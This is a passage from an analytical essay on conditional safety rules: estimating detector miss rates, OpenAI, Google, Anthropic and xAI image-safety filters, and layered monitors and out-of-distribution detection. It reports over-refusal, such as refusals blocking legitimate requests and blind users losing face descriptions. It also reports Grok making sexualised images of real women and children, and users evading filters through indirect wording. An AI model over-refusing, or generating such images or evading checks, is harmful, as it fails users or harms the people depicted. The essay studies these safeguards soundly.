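Butler and Finelli described a similar limit in safety engineering in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that tests can't establish the extremely low failure rates that critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those rates either. An m_h of 1% is a much less strict requirement, but it is hard to test because the relevant photographs are so rare.

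The tester can save a lot of work by looking only at photographs to which the labeller gives a listed word. In the earlier example, the labeller put "gorilla" on 10,000 real gorillas and 100 people a day, so checking about 30,000 photographs would turn up 300 people. For "dog", with 40 million correct uses a day, finding that many people would mean checking about 120 million photographs. Somebody must also be allowed to look at the photographs, which is a serious obstacle for a private photo library.

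Each change to the detector requires more testing. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every fix, because the fix may have introduced other faults. If engineers retrain the detector on the misses they found, they need another 300 cases to test it, because the old ones are now part of its training data.

### Searching for the right photographs

Testers can look for harmful cases where they are more common, but this can easily bias the result. User complaints are the worst source because, once the rule is running, users see a harmful label only when the detector has missed the person. A collection of complaints would therefore make m_h look like 100%. Zunger's remark about photographs in which Google's software had found no face is weak evidence about m_h for the same reason. If a filter was relying on faces, only photographs like those could still get a harmful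 label.

The opposite mistake is to collect the test photographs by running the trigger detector. The set will then contain no pictures of people that the detector misses, so m_h will look like 0%. Using another detector reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. When m_h is 40% in the example with easy and hard photographs, the measured value falls to 33% if the tester keeps only the pictures in which a second detector of the same kind finds someone.

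Another option is to make the labeller err more often by lowering its threshold or using an older version. This quickly produces more cases, but the current labeller gets many of those photographs right. These are probably easier on average than the ones it gets wrong, so the test will tend to underestimate m_h.

Testers can also collect photographs taken in conditions they know are difficult. Suppose they find 100 dark harmful cases and 100 well-lit ones, and the detector misses 40 of the dark ones and 1 of the well-lit ones. The miss rate in this sample is 20.5%, but that depends on the testers having made half of the photographs dark. If a tenth of the harmful cases in real use are dark, m_h is 4.9%, and the conditional rule is better than deletion in the earlier example. If four-fifths are dark, m_h is 32%, and the rule is much worse than deletion. To know which figure is closer, testers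 need to know how often real harmful cases are dark, which again requires a sample of real harmful cases.

Synthetic pictures have the same problem. A tester can darken, blur or crop ordinary portraits until the labeller makes a harmful mistake, then check whether the detector still finds the person. This can produce thousands of cases in an afternoon, but it covers only the kinds of damage that the tester thought of. A program that searches for tiny pixel changes may find ones that fool only that labeller, which makes the detector look better than it is. Searching for pictures that fool both models can prove that such pictures exist and help engineers find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

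Fixing the errors that the search finds can also make the two models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for separately written programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If engineers retrain the labeller and the detector on the same collection of dark portraits, both should improve on such images. Both models' remaining errors will then tend to be on the kinds of photographs that the collection left out.

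## The same rule in current image generators and assistants

Image generators and chat assistants now follow rules much like the one for photo tags. The trigger may be a child in an uploaded photograph, a real person, a face, or a user who seems to be under 18. The software then withholds an edit, a picture, a name or a topic rather than a tag. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was an early version with public code. The companies behind today's popular products mostly don't publish their thresholds, though OpenAI has published test results for one of its trigger detectors.

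### A child in the picture

In March 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users create and edit pictures with its GPT-4o model. Users could edit uploaded photographs of adults, but not of children. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the feature, describes the classifier behind this rule. The classifier labels each upload as having no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. It is designed to return "child" for a picture with both an adult and a child, so a parent couldn't edit a family portrait, even to change the background.

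OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, some of them photorealistic and some not:

| Class | Images | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 99% | 90.5% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 77.6% | 80% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 97% | 80% |

A recall of 99% means the classifier missed 1% of the people. It failed to classify 3% of the children, about 33, as children.

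Much of the classifier's error on adults was deliberate. OpenAI tuned it to call borderline cases "child", so it errs on the side of caution about age. It misclassified about 206 of the 919 adults in the test. Since it overlooked only about 20 people of any age, it must have taken at least 186 adults, a fifth of those tested, for children.

In real use, a larger share of the "child" results would probably be wrong, because the test contained more children than adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs of people show a child. The classifier would flag 97 of them, along with about 180 of the 900 photographs of adults. Nearly two-thirds of the photographs it blocked would show only adults.

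OpenAI had based this classifier on one it built for its video generator, Sora. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the counts for the older version, which missed 34 of 1,589 realistic children (2.1%) and flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults (2.6%). The newer classifier flagged far more adults without missing fewer children. It wasn't necessarily worse, since the later test may have included more teenagers and young-looking adults. But when the company picks the photographs, the difference between a 2% and a 3% miss rate may not mean much.

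The Sora classifier also flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious children, such as cartoons and sketches, although OpenAI's policy allowed users to animate them as long as the result wasn't sexual. OpenAI warned that age-prediction models may underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. Adults in those groups would then have more legitimate edits blocked than other adults would.

Sora refused to animate uploaded pictures that showed someone under 18. It could still make a video of a child from a written request, but with much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content.

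The 3% is the overall miss rate, m, while m_h is the miss rate on photographs of children that somebody wants to edit harmfully. m_h could well be higher, because these users choose their own photographs and can try again after a refusal. But a miss doesn't automatically produce a harmful picture, since OpenAI also checks uploads against known abuse material and runs separate filters on the request and the finished image.

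Extra caution elsewhere in the system also blocks some acceptable requests. In tests based on conversations with people who were trying to defeat the safeguards, OpenAI compared the filters alone with the filters plus refusals by the chat model. The refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share of acceptable requests fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the refusals made almost no difference to either figure. The acceptable requests that were refused therefore seem to be mostly ones that look suspicious, which are also the requests a child detector would affect most.

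### Newer tests measure the whole system

OpenAI's more recent reports have no figures for the child classifier. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar trigger. If a classifier finds a possible minor in an upload, the system applies tighter thresholds to any video based on that upload. But the report gives error rates only for broad categories such as violence and sexual content.

The newest equivalent, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), measures how often prompts written to produce forbidden images succeed. For the two new models, 1.09% and 1.41% of these prompts led to an unsafe image that the filters would have let through, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. For sexual content, the figures were 0.52% and 1.04%, compared with 2.07%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

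For users, this is a more useful measure than a classifier's miss rate, because it counts what they would see. It is less useful for judging a conditional rule, because it doesn't show which step failed. If a forbidden picture of a child gets through, the system may have missed the child, or recognised the child and misjudged the rest of the picture.

The report on the previous version contains a result that bears directly on m_h. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares the standard mode with a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts in both modes, several times over in the thinking mode:

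| Mode | Images generated | Images that broke the rules | Share of those that the filters missed | Share of all images that broke the rules and got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 3.9% | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 12.5% | 0.84% |

The thinking mode produced forbidden images less than a third as often, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them, so forbidden images got past the filters almost as often. Perhaps the forbidden images that the better model still produces are mostly hard to detect. A better labeller might have the same effect.

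The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI repeated the prompts in the thinking mode, so a few difficult ones could account for many of the 58 misses. Another AI model also judged which images broke the rules, so an image that both that model and the filters failed to catch wouldn't count as a miss.

### Google leaves part of the rule to developers

Developers who used Google's Imagen generator could choose whether it would depict people of all ages, adults only or nobody, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. A filter that a child in the picture would trigger was therefore on by default in some versions of the model and off in others.

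Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel* warned that Google would shut Imagen down as early as June 2026 and directed developers to its Gemini image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers one of these models. It lists the kinds of content Google tries to prevent, but it gives no error rates for the filters and doesn't explain how they handle uncertain cases.

Google returns a code that identifies which filter blocked a picture. The code helps explain a complaint on its developer forum, *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*. The developer wanted Google's video generator, Veo, to animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path. Veo blocked the request, although another Google model had generated the picture and the developer had set Veo to allow people of all ages.

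The detector was right, although the developer called this a false positive. The picture showed a child, and Google Cloud lists the error code under "Child". The more likely cause is the rule itself. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, Veo depicts children only if the developer has chosen that setting and Google has put the project on an approved list. Someone counting refusals of harmless pictures would blame the detector for this one, but a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent it.

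### A real person in the picture

OpenAI's older DALL·E image generators tried to block every picture of a public figure, which is like deleting a label for every image. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a conditional rule that allowed images of adult public figures but limited erotic, violent and hateful ones, and let public figures opt out of being depicted. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes this as part of a move away from "blanket refusals".

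OpenAI was stricter with video. Sora 2 blocked real people unless they had agreed to appear through its cameo feature. In OpenAI's tests, its filters stopped 98.4% of the forbidden sexual videos that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. The difference is consistent with tighter limits for real people, but one set of prompts may have been harder than the other. The figures also don't show how often a person detector misses people, since cameos are identified to the system in advance as real people.

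xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a rule about real people only after its chatbot, Grok, had caused harm on a huge scale. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported estimates that it had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* adds more than 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days.

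On 9 January 2026, X restricted image editing to paying users, who could still edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Futurism notes that Grok's web version also still made such images for free. The following week, X announced that the Grok account would no longer make these edits for any user, paying or not. DW quotes a second, weaker restriction, which blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such pictures were illegal.

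Grok withholds a revealing edit when the person in the picture is real. xAI does not seem to have published how often Grok fails to detect a real person, or what it does when it can't tell. Deciding whether a person is real is harder than the problem OpenAI's child classifier has to solve. A classifier can judge whether a picture looks like a photograph, but a convincing picture of an invented woman does too. To apply the rule to new pictures, the software may have to recognise whose face it has just drawn.

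### What went wrong with Grok's restrictions

In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). One of the women was the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the pictures were stylised and others looked like photographs.

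Many of these cases could be due to gaps in the rule rather than failures to detect a person, and even a perfect detector would not have closed those gaps. X's January statement concerned the Grok account and Grok inside X, but the pictures were on a separate website. If a user generated a picture from a written description instead of editing a photograph, only the weaker restriction applied, and only in some countries.

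Other pictures may have got through because Grok detected the woman in the picture but failed to classify the request as sexual. InternetUA reports that users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly.

The pictures of men that Engadget describes probably weren't detection failures either. The announced rule covered all real people, and the pedestrian tests showed no sign that detectors miss men more often than women. More likely, xAI applied a narrower rule than it announced, or its filter for revealing images worked better on women's bodies.

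Weak enforcement explains at least some of the rest. After Wired contacted the company, some of the pictures became unavailable, and X removed several posts for breaking its existing rules. Someone had to look for those posts, but removing them didn't require a better detector or a broader rule.

These reports don't show how many pictures resulted from each cause. To find out, an investigator would need xAI's records of which filters ran on each request and what they returned. None of the reported cases clearly involves a detector that overlooked a person, but an outsider usually couldn't recognise such a case.

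According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence so far that the new restrictions worked. This is weaker than evidence that they failed, but xAI is the party that could supply the missing evidence, so it is reasonable to hold its absence against the company.

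xAI has placed the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued one of them for allegedly making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, quotes the company's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Lawsuits may deter some people, but they come after Grok has made the picture, whereas the point of a conditional rule is to stop it from doing so.

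### A face that triggers the withholding of a name

Assistants that can interpret pictures may recognise the people in them, which could help a stalker identify a stranger. In the system prompts it published in 2024, Anthropic addressed this with a rule in ordinary English. These prompts are instructions that its assistant, Claude, receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". If an image contained a human face, Claude was not to name the person or mention anything it could know only by recognising them. It could discuss someone the user had named, but without confirming that the picture showed that person. If there was no face, Claude was to respond normally.

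A face triggers this rule, which covers far more than a list of forbidden words could. For example, "the 44th president at a lectern" identifies Barack Obama without naming him, and Anthropic's wording prohibits that too.

A single model finds the face, applies the rule and writes the answer. It gives no separate score for "face", so an engineer can't lower a threshold to make the rule apply in doubtful cases. Anthropic could instruct the model to assume a face is present when in doubt, but would have no number showing which cases the model treats as doubtful.

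A tester can still show the model photographs, ask who is in them and count how often it names someone. But when it does, the tester won't know whether it failed to detect the face or detected it and didn't follow the instruction. Asking "Is there a face in this picture?" in a separate conversation helps only a little, because the question may make the model more likely to detect one.

OpenAI adopted a similar policy in 2023, when it let ChatGPT interpret images. The GPT-4V system card reported that the model could be steered to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. This rate is for the whole system and does not measure how many harmless questions about people the model also refused.

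OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports both errors for a closely related rule about voices. The version of GPT-4o it describes correctly refused to identify a speaker in 98% of the cases where it should have refused, and correctly complied in 83% of the cases where it should have complied. A model that refuses nearly all the requests it should can therefore still refuse many requests it should answer, though the balance may be quite different for faces.

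Blind people have objected to such refusals. Before ChatGPT's image feature was widely available, OpenAI tested it with Be My Eyes, an app that describes pictures and surroundings to blind users. OpenAI's 2023 system card reported that these users wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told The New York Times that year that he was disappointed when the app stopped describing faces. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

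Mosen had lost descriptions as well as names. A rule against identifying people doesn't require withholding descriptions, since "a smiling man with grey hair" fits millions of men. But a model trained to limit descriptions of faces may omit more than its instructions require, and blind users are least able to fill in what is missing.

### The user's predicted age

OpenAI also tries to predict whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, rather than from a picture. If it predicts that they are, ChatGPT avoids immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy and first-person sexual or violent role play, according to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*. If the prediction is uncertain, the user also gets the under-18 version.

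OpenAI does not seem to have published how often the prediction is wrong, but an invented example shows what failing closed can and can't do. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are under 18, that the model's prediction is uncertain for 20% of all users, and that it misclassifies 5% of the remaining minors as adults.

| When the model is unsure | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who get the under-18 version because the model is unsure |
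| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the adult version (fail open) | 24,000 | 0 |
| Show the under-18 version (fail closed) | 4,000 | 180,000 |

Failing closed protects 20,000 more minors but restricts nine adults for each of them. It doesn't protect the other 4,000, because the model wrongly classifies them as adults with high confidence. Requiring more confidence for an adult classification would move some of the 4,000 into the uncertain group, but many more adults would move with them.

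An error in age prediction also lasts longer than an error with photographs. A face detector that misses someone in a dark room may find the same person in the next picture, but a wrong age prediction affects every conversation until the model changes its estimate or the user corrects it. An adult wrongly treated as a minor has a reason to complain about the restrictions, while a 15-year-old who gets the adult version may be happy with it. Complaints will therefore reveal mostly false alarms and few misses.

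The two kinds of age trigger can apply to the same request. Sora 2 had stricter limits for users who seemed to be under 18, and separate, even tighter limits for uploads that seemed to show a minor. A 30-year-old who uploaded a picture of a child would trigger only the upload limits, while a teenager who uploaded a picture of a dog would trigger only the limits for young users.

### Which rules publish a miss rate and which fail closed

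| Trigger | What the rule withholds | Published miss rate for the trigger | When the detector is unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child in an uploaded photograph (OpenAI, 2025) | Any edit of the photograph | 3% | Withholds |
| A real person in a photograph (xAI, 2026) | Edits that put the person in revealing clothing | None found | Not stated |
| A face in an image (Anthropic, 2024, and OpenAI, 2023) | The person's name and, for Anthropic, identifying details | None; OpenAI reported refusals of over 98% | No threshold to set |
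| A user who seems to be under 18 (ChatGPT) | Romantic, sexual and some violent role play | None found | Withholds |

Only the child classifier has a published miss rate for the trigger itself, and that figure dates from March 2025. The two rules that clearly fail closed both protect minors, and they mostly inconvenience adults. OpenAI evidently considers a blocked holiday photograph or a tamer conversation a small drawback compared with that protection. The same choice is harder for faces, because some of the people it disadvantages are blind and have asked for more information about the people around them.

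## Checking the detector with another detector

If the trigger detector misses people, engineers can add a third model that tries to recognise when the detector is likely to be wrong. Engineers who build self-driving cars and robots call such a model a monitor. In a photo app, it would withhold the listed labels when the detector found nobody but the monitor's score suggested that this result was unreliable. But a monitor can fail too, and guarding against its failures leads to a regress:

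1. The labeller gives harmful labels to some images of people, and nobody can list those images in advance.
2. Engineers therefore add a trigger detector to recognise images of people.
3. The detector misses the people in some of those images, and nobody can list these in advance either.
4. Engineers therefore add a monitor to recognise images on which the detector is unreliable.
5. The monitor also learns from examples and also meets inputs that nobody foresaw, so it fails on some of them.
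6. A fourth model that checks the monitor has the same weakness, and so does a fifth.

The argument depends on step 5, which assumes that every added check is another perception model whose failures nobody can list in advance. A different kind of check, such as a person looking at the photograph, might end the regress. Step 5 also sets no minimum failure rate, so a monitor that failed on one photograph in a billion would still satisfy it.

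### The detector's own confidence

The easiest monitor to add is the detector's own confidence score. A system that withholds the listed labels when the score is doubtful fails closed, but this doesn't help when the detector misses someone with high confidence. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that neural networks are often overconfident. Their softmax probabilities don't necessarily match the real chance of an error.

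Engineers can measure doubt better by running the detector many times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the score for "person" varies between 0.1 and 0.7 across runs, the result is doubtful. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods like this are still either too slow for a moving vehicle or too unreliable for safety-critical use. A photo app can run more slowly than a car's detector, but 20 runs on each of a billion photographs would be expensive. The extra runs also don't help if they all miss the person for the same reason.

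A monitor that scores each box a detector draws also has nothing to score when the detector draws none. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found this gap in the standard test of how well such monitors handle unfamiliar objects. In one part of the test, a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes on 59% of the images, so the published scores covered only the other 41%. If the detector overlooked a camel and mistook a rock for a car, the test would count only the "car". Overlooked objects are the ones that matter for a conditional rule, because it leaves the label in place when the detector misses a person.

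A monitor can avoid this by looking for misses directly. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a second model on the internal features of a traffic sign detector to raise an alarm when the detector missed a sign. *LFA* (2026) describes a version for driving scenes. During training, it marks a picture as an error if any real object in it has no matching box. Some earlier monitors learned from an average accuracy for the whole picture, which could hide a single missed object.

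An engineer could train such an alarm on photographs in which the trigger detector missed somebody. The alarm would probably catch more misses of the same kinds, but the training set can include only misses that someone has already found. The alarm also uses the detector's features, so if those are nearly the same for a person in reflective clothing as for a road sign, it may miss the person too.

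### Disagreement between detectors

Another option is to run several detectors and withhold the label if they disagree. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares this approach to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined output should be better than any single model's. The paper describes an early system for flagging objects that a self-driving car's detector has missed.

Disagreement reveals a miss only if at least one detector finds the person. When all the detectors miss the same person, their outputs match and the monitor flags nothing. As the example with easy and hard photographs showed, this can happen far more often than one would expect from the detectors' separate miss rates.

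A car can also compare successive frames of video. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the first and third frames but not the second, it has probably missed somebody in the second. This check doesn't work on a single photograph, though an app could compare several shots taken within a few seconds.

### Image quality

A program can measure how dark, blurred or noisy a photograph is and withhold listed labels when the quality is too low. Ferreira and colleagues report that such checks are good at detecting faulty sensors and changes in light or weather, and that engineers have used them to find water droplets in driving images. The checks are poor at detecting unfamiliar content, such as winter clothes when the detector was trained only on summer pictures.

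Step 5 applies only partly to this check. Average brightness is a simple calculation, so an engineer knows exactly what it will do with any photograph. But the engineer doesn't know which photographs the detector will miss, and many of them may be bright and sharp, like the two studio portraits that Clarifai's tagger marked "no person". Average brightness can also be normal when a friend stands in shadow in front of a bright window. The check would also remove correct labels from many pictures of owls at night and fish in dim aquariums.

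### A test for unfamiliar pictures

The most ambitious monitor tries to recognise any picture unlike those the detector learned from, without a list of what might be unusual. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution input. A leading method is Mahalanobis++, from Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025). Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, set out its formula, which a person detector could use as follows:

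1. Run the photograph through the network and take its features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final scores.
2. Divide every number by the length of the list (the square root of the sum of the squares), so that the list has length 1. Call the result f.
3. Do the same for the training photographs. Calculate the average list μ for each class, here "person" and "nobody", and a single table Σ of how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together.
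4. Calculate the photograph's squared distance from each class: (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).
5. Take the smaller of the two distances. If it is above a threshold, treat the photograph as unfamiliar and withhold the listed labels.

The Σ⁻¹ in the formula gives more weight to differences in features that vary little across the training pictures. Suppose a photograph matches the "person" average on all but two features, which vary independently. It is off by 0.02 on the first, where training pictures typically vary by 0.01, and by 0.03 on the second, where they typically vary by 0.03. Its squared distance from the "person" average is (0.02 / 0.01)² + (0.03 / 0.03)² = 5. If its squared distance from the "nobody" average is 12, the score is the smaller of the two, 5. With a threshold of 9, the photograph counts as familiar.

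Step 2 distinguishes Mahalanobis++ from the older Mahalanobis score, which depended heavily on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar pictures with short vectors could pass as familiar.

The method can only use features the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the older Mahalanobis score to flag pictures of dogs. That training didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented the two similarly. The score ranked a dog as less familiar than a picture from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

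A person detector could fail in the same way. If someone in a costume produces features close to the average for "nobody", the detector misses the person and the monitor treats the picture as familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and ensembles don't fix this, because they still measure whether the features are unusual or the prediction is uncertain, not whether the picture is of a new kind.

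### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the test accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The result is called FPR@95, and lower is better. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 scoring methods with one strong image classifier, EVA02-L. These are the results of the best method on each of four benchmarks:

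| Unfamiliar pictures | Share accepted as familiar |
| --- | --- |
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set that its makers checked by hand | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard because its 655 pictures come from ImageNet itself. Annotators originally put each picture in one of 1,000 classes, but it belongs in none of them. For example, they labelled a picture of a Denison barb, a kind of fish, "electric ray". Across eight classifiers, the best methods accepted between 64% and 80% of these pictures.

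The choice of model also matters a lot. On NINCO, EVA02-L accepts 16.9% of the images, while a method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) that compares images with words accepts 60.9%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues got their best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about 51%, from a model that also compares images with words. They gave it the names of the familiar classes and thousands of AI-generated names for similar things outside those classes. When they instead gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar things, it accepted only 6%. The model could evidently tell most of these pictures apart when given a list of what might turn up, but according to step 5, nobody can write that list in advance.

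Lee and Kang found a related problem with monitors that engineers train on examples of unfamiliar pictures. Testers usually check such a monitor on other pictures from the same collection, so it can score well by learning to recognise the collection. Lee and Kang instead tested it on a collection it had never seen. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a monitor ranks an unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a familiar one:

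| Familiar pictures | Trained monitor, same collection | Trained monitor, new collection | Score with no such training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the training made the monitor worse at recognising new kinds of unfamiliar pictures. This is a good reason to distrust an alarm tested only on the kinds of misses it learned from. Lighter tuning, in which the engineer chooses a single number using data set aside for that purpose, still worked.

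None of these figures estimates how often a monitor would catch a missed person. The benchmarks test whether an object belongs to a new class, whereas a trigger detector has already been trained on the class "person" and misses people because of things like lighting, posture and clothing.

Recognizing unfamiliar pictures is also different from recognizing the detector's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 80.4% of brightened ones. A monitor that perfectly separated the two would reject all the brightened pictures, including the 80.4% that the classifier got right, and accept all the ordinary ones, including the 6.3% that it got wrong. A perfect test for unfamiliar pictures could therefore still accept many pictures in which the detector missed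 a person.

### What familiar examples can teach

A better training method might produce a test that works on everything. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends that work. In their setting, all the training examples are familiar. Detection is learnable if, with enough examples, a single method gets as close as desired to the best available test for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the problem allows.

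Detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable if the problem allows every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources. The two sources can then overlap, so the same picture could come from either, and additional familiar examples don't determine how the detector should treat it.

Detection can be impossible to learn even if the two never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of tests that meets three conditions:

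- The family has limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do.
- For every input, at least one test in the family would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a test in the family can accept as familiar.

Roughly, the training pictures leave gaps between them, and they don't show whether a new picture that falls into a gap is familiar.

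Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs and the family contains nearly every possible rule for sorting them. Digital photographs meet the first requirement, since each has a limited number of pixels and colours, but no real network could represent nearly every way of sorting all possible photographs.

Another positive result covers problems where familiar data can come from only a finite number of sources. In these problems, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single test in the family comes close to the best possible result on both the familiar inputs and every allowed kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a "universally working"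 method.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They use a weaker definition of learnability, under which the number of examples needed can differ from case to case. Under this definition, detection is learnable if a gap of some fixed size always separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures.

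Many photographs that are hard for a trigger detector probably have no such gap around them. Someone can darken a clear portrait in tiny steps until the detector misses the person, and no single step takes the picture from familiar to unfamiliar. This is a reason to doubt any monitor that is supposed to handle every photograph, but the theorems don't show that a particular monitor works badly on the photographs people take.

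### When more checks are enough

An endless series can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, and few people find that worrying. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that whether a regress is vicious can depend on its benefits and drawbacks. That seems the right way to judge a chain of detectors, because engineers can stop adding them whenever the remaining harm is small enough.

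Suppose each check catches a fixed share c of the harmful labels that got past the earlier ones. If there would be H harmful labels a day without any checks, the number left after k checks is

H × (1 − c)^k

With H = 500 and c = 90%, one check leaves 50 harmful labels a day, two leave 5 and three leave 0.5. Six checks leave about one every five and a half years. If real checks worked like this, the regress would be harmless.

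The photographs that one check misses tend to be harder for the next. Suppose 400 of the 500 are easy, and each check catches 95% of them. Another 80 are hard, and each check catches half. The last 20 are unlike anything in any model's training data, and no check catches them. The table compares this chain with one in which every check catches 84%, the share that the first check catches in this example.

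The last column shows how many correct labels are lost to false alarms among the 35 million daily animal photographs without people. The trigger detector wrongly withholds labels on 2% of these photographs. Each later check wrongly withholds 5% of the labels still showing, which is the share of familiar pictures that the benchmarks' usual threshold rejects.

| Checks | Harmful labels left, if each check catches 84% | Harmful labels left, if the survivors get harder | Share that the newest check catches, if the survivors get harder | Correct labels lost to false alarms |
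| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 84% | 0.7 million |
| 2 | 13 | 41 | 49% | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 27% | 4.0 million |
| 4 | 0.3 | 25 | 17% | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22.5 | 10% | 7.1 million |
| 6 | 0.008 | 21.3 | 6% | 8.5 million |

If the survivors get harder, even an endless chain leaves 20 harmful labels a day.

This can happen even if every check catches some of what is left. Suppose the first check catches 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The share that survives is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which never falls below about 29%. If the shares caught fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the harm shrinks towards zero, but it takes 99 checks to reduce it to 1%. So the reply that each layer shrinks the harm works only if the share caught doesn't fall too fast.

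The share caught doesn't have to fall at every step. If most of the missed photographs are dark, an image-quality check might catch more of them than the trigger detector did. Engineers should therefore add checks that work differently from the existing ones. But they can design a check for dark photographs only because they know darkness is a problem, and once they have dealt with the known problems, the photographs still missed will mostly have problems that nobody anticipated.

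### When to stop adding checks

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the harm a monitor prevents, the harm that still gets through, and how much the monitor reduces the system's usefulness. For the chain in the table, we can combine these into one total. It again counts a harmful label as much as a million lost correct ones, and it includes the 15 million correct labels a day that the rule withholds from animal photographs with people in them.

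If the cases that slip past each check are harder for the next one to catch, the total loss is equivalent to 96 million labels a day with one check, 49 million with three, 44.6 million with five and 44.7 million with six. Five checks are therefore best, and slightly better than deleting the animal names, where the loss is 50 million. If every check catches 84% of the cases that reach it, the best chain has four checks and a loss of only 21 million. Even then, false alarms make it worth stopping before the harm reaches zero.

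The comparison with deletion depends heavily on how many photographs get past every check. If 30 got past instead of 20, with 10 fewer easy ones, the best chain would cost about 55 million, and deletion would be better. If none got past, the chain would cost about 25 million. Nobody seems to have measured this number for a real photo service. To measure it, engineers would have to test the whole chain on real harmful cases.

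They would also have to repeat the test as people's pictures change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends using a monitor's alarms to decide when to retrain the main model, and notes that the monitor may need retraining too.

### Certainty and "good enough"

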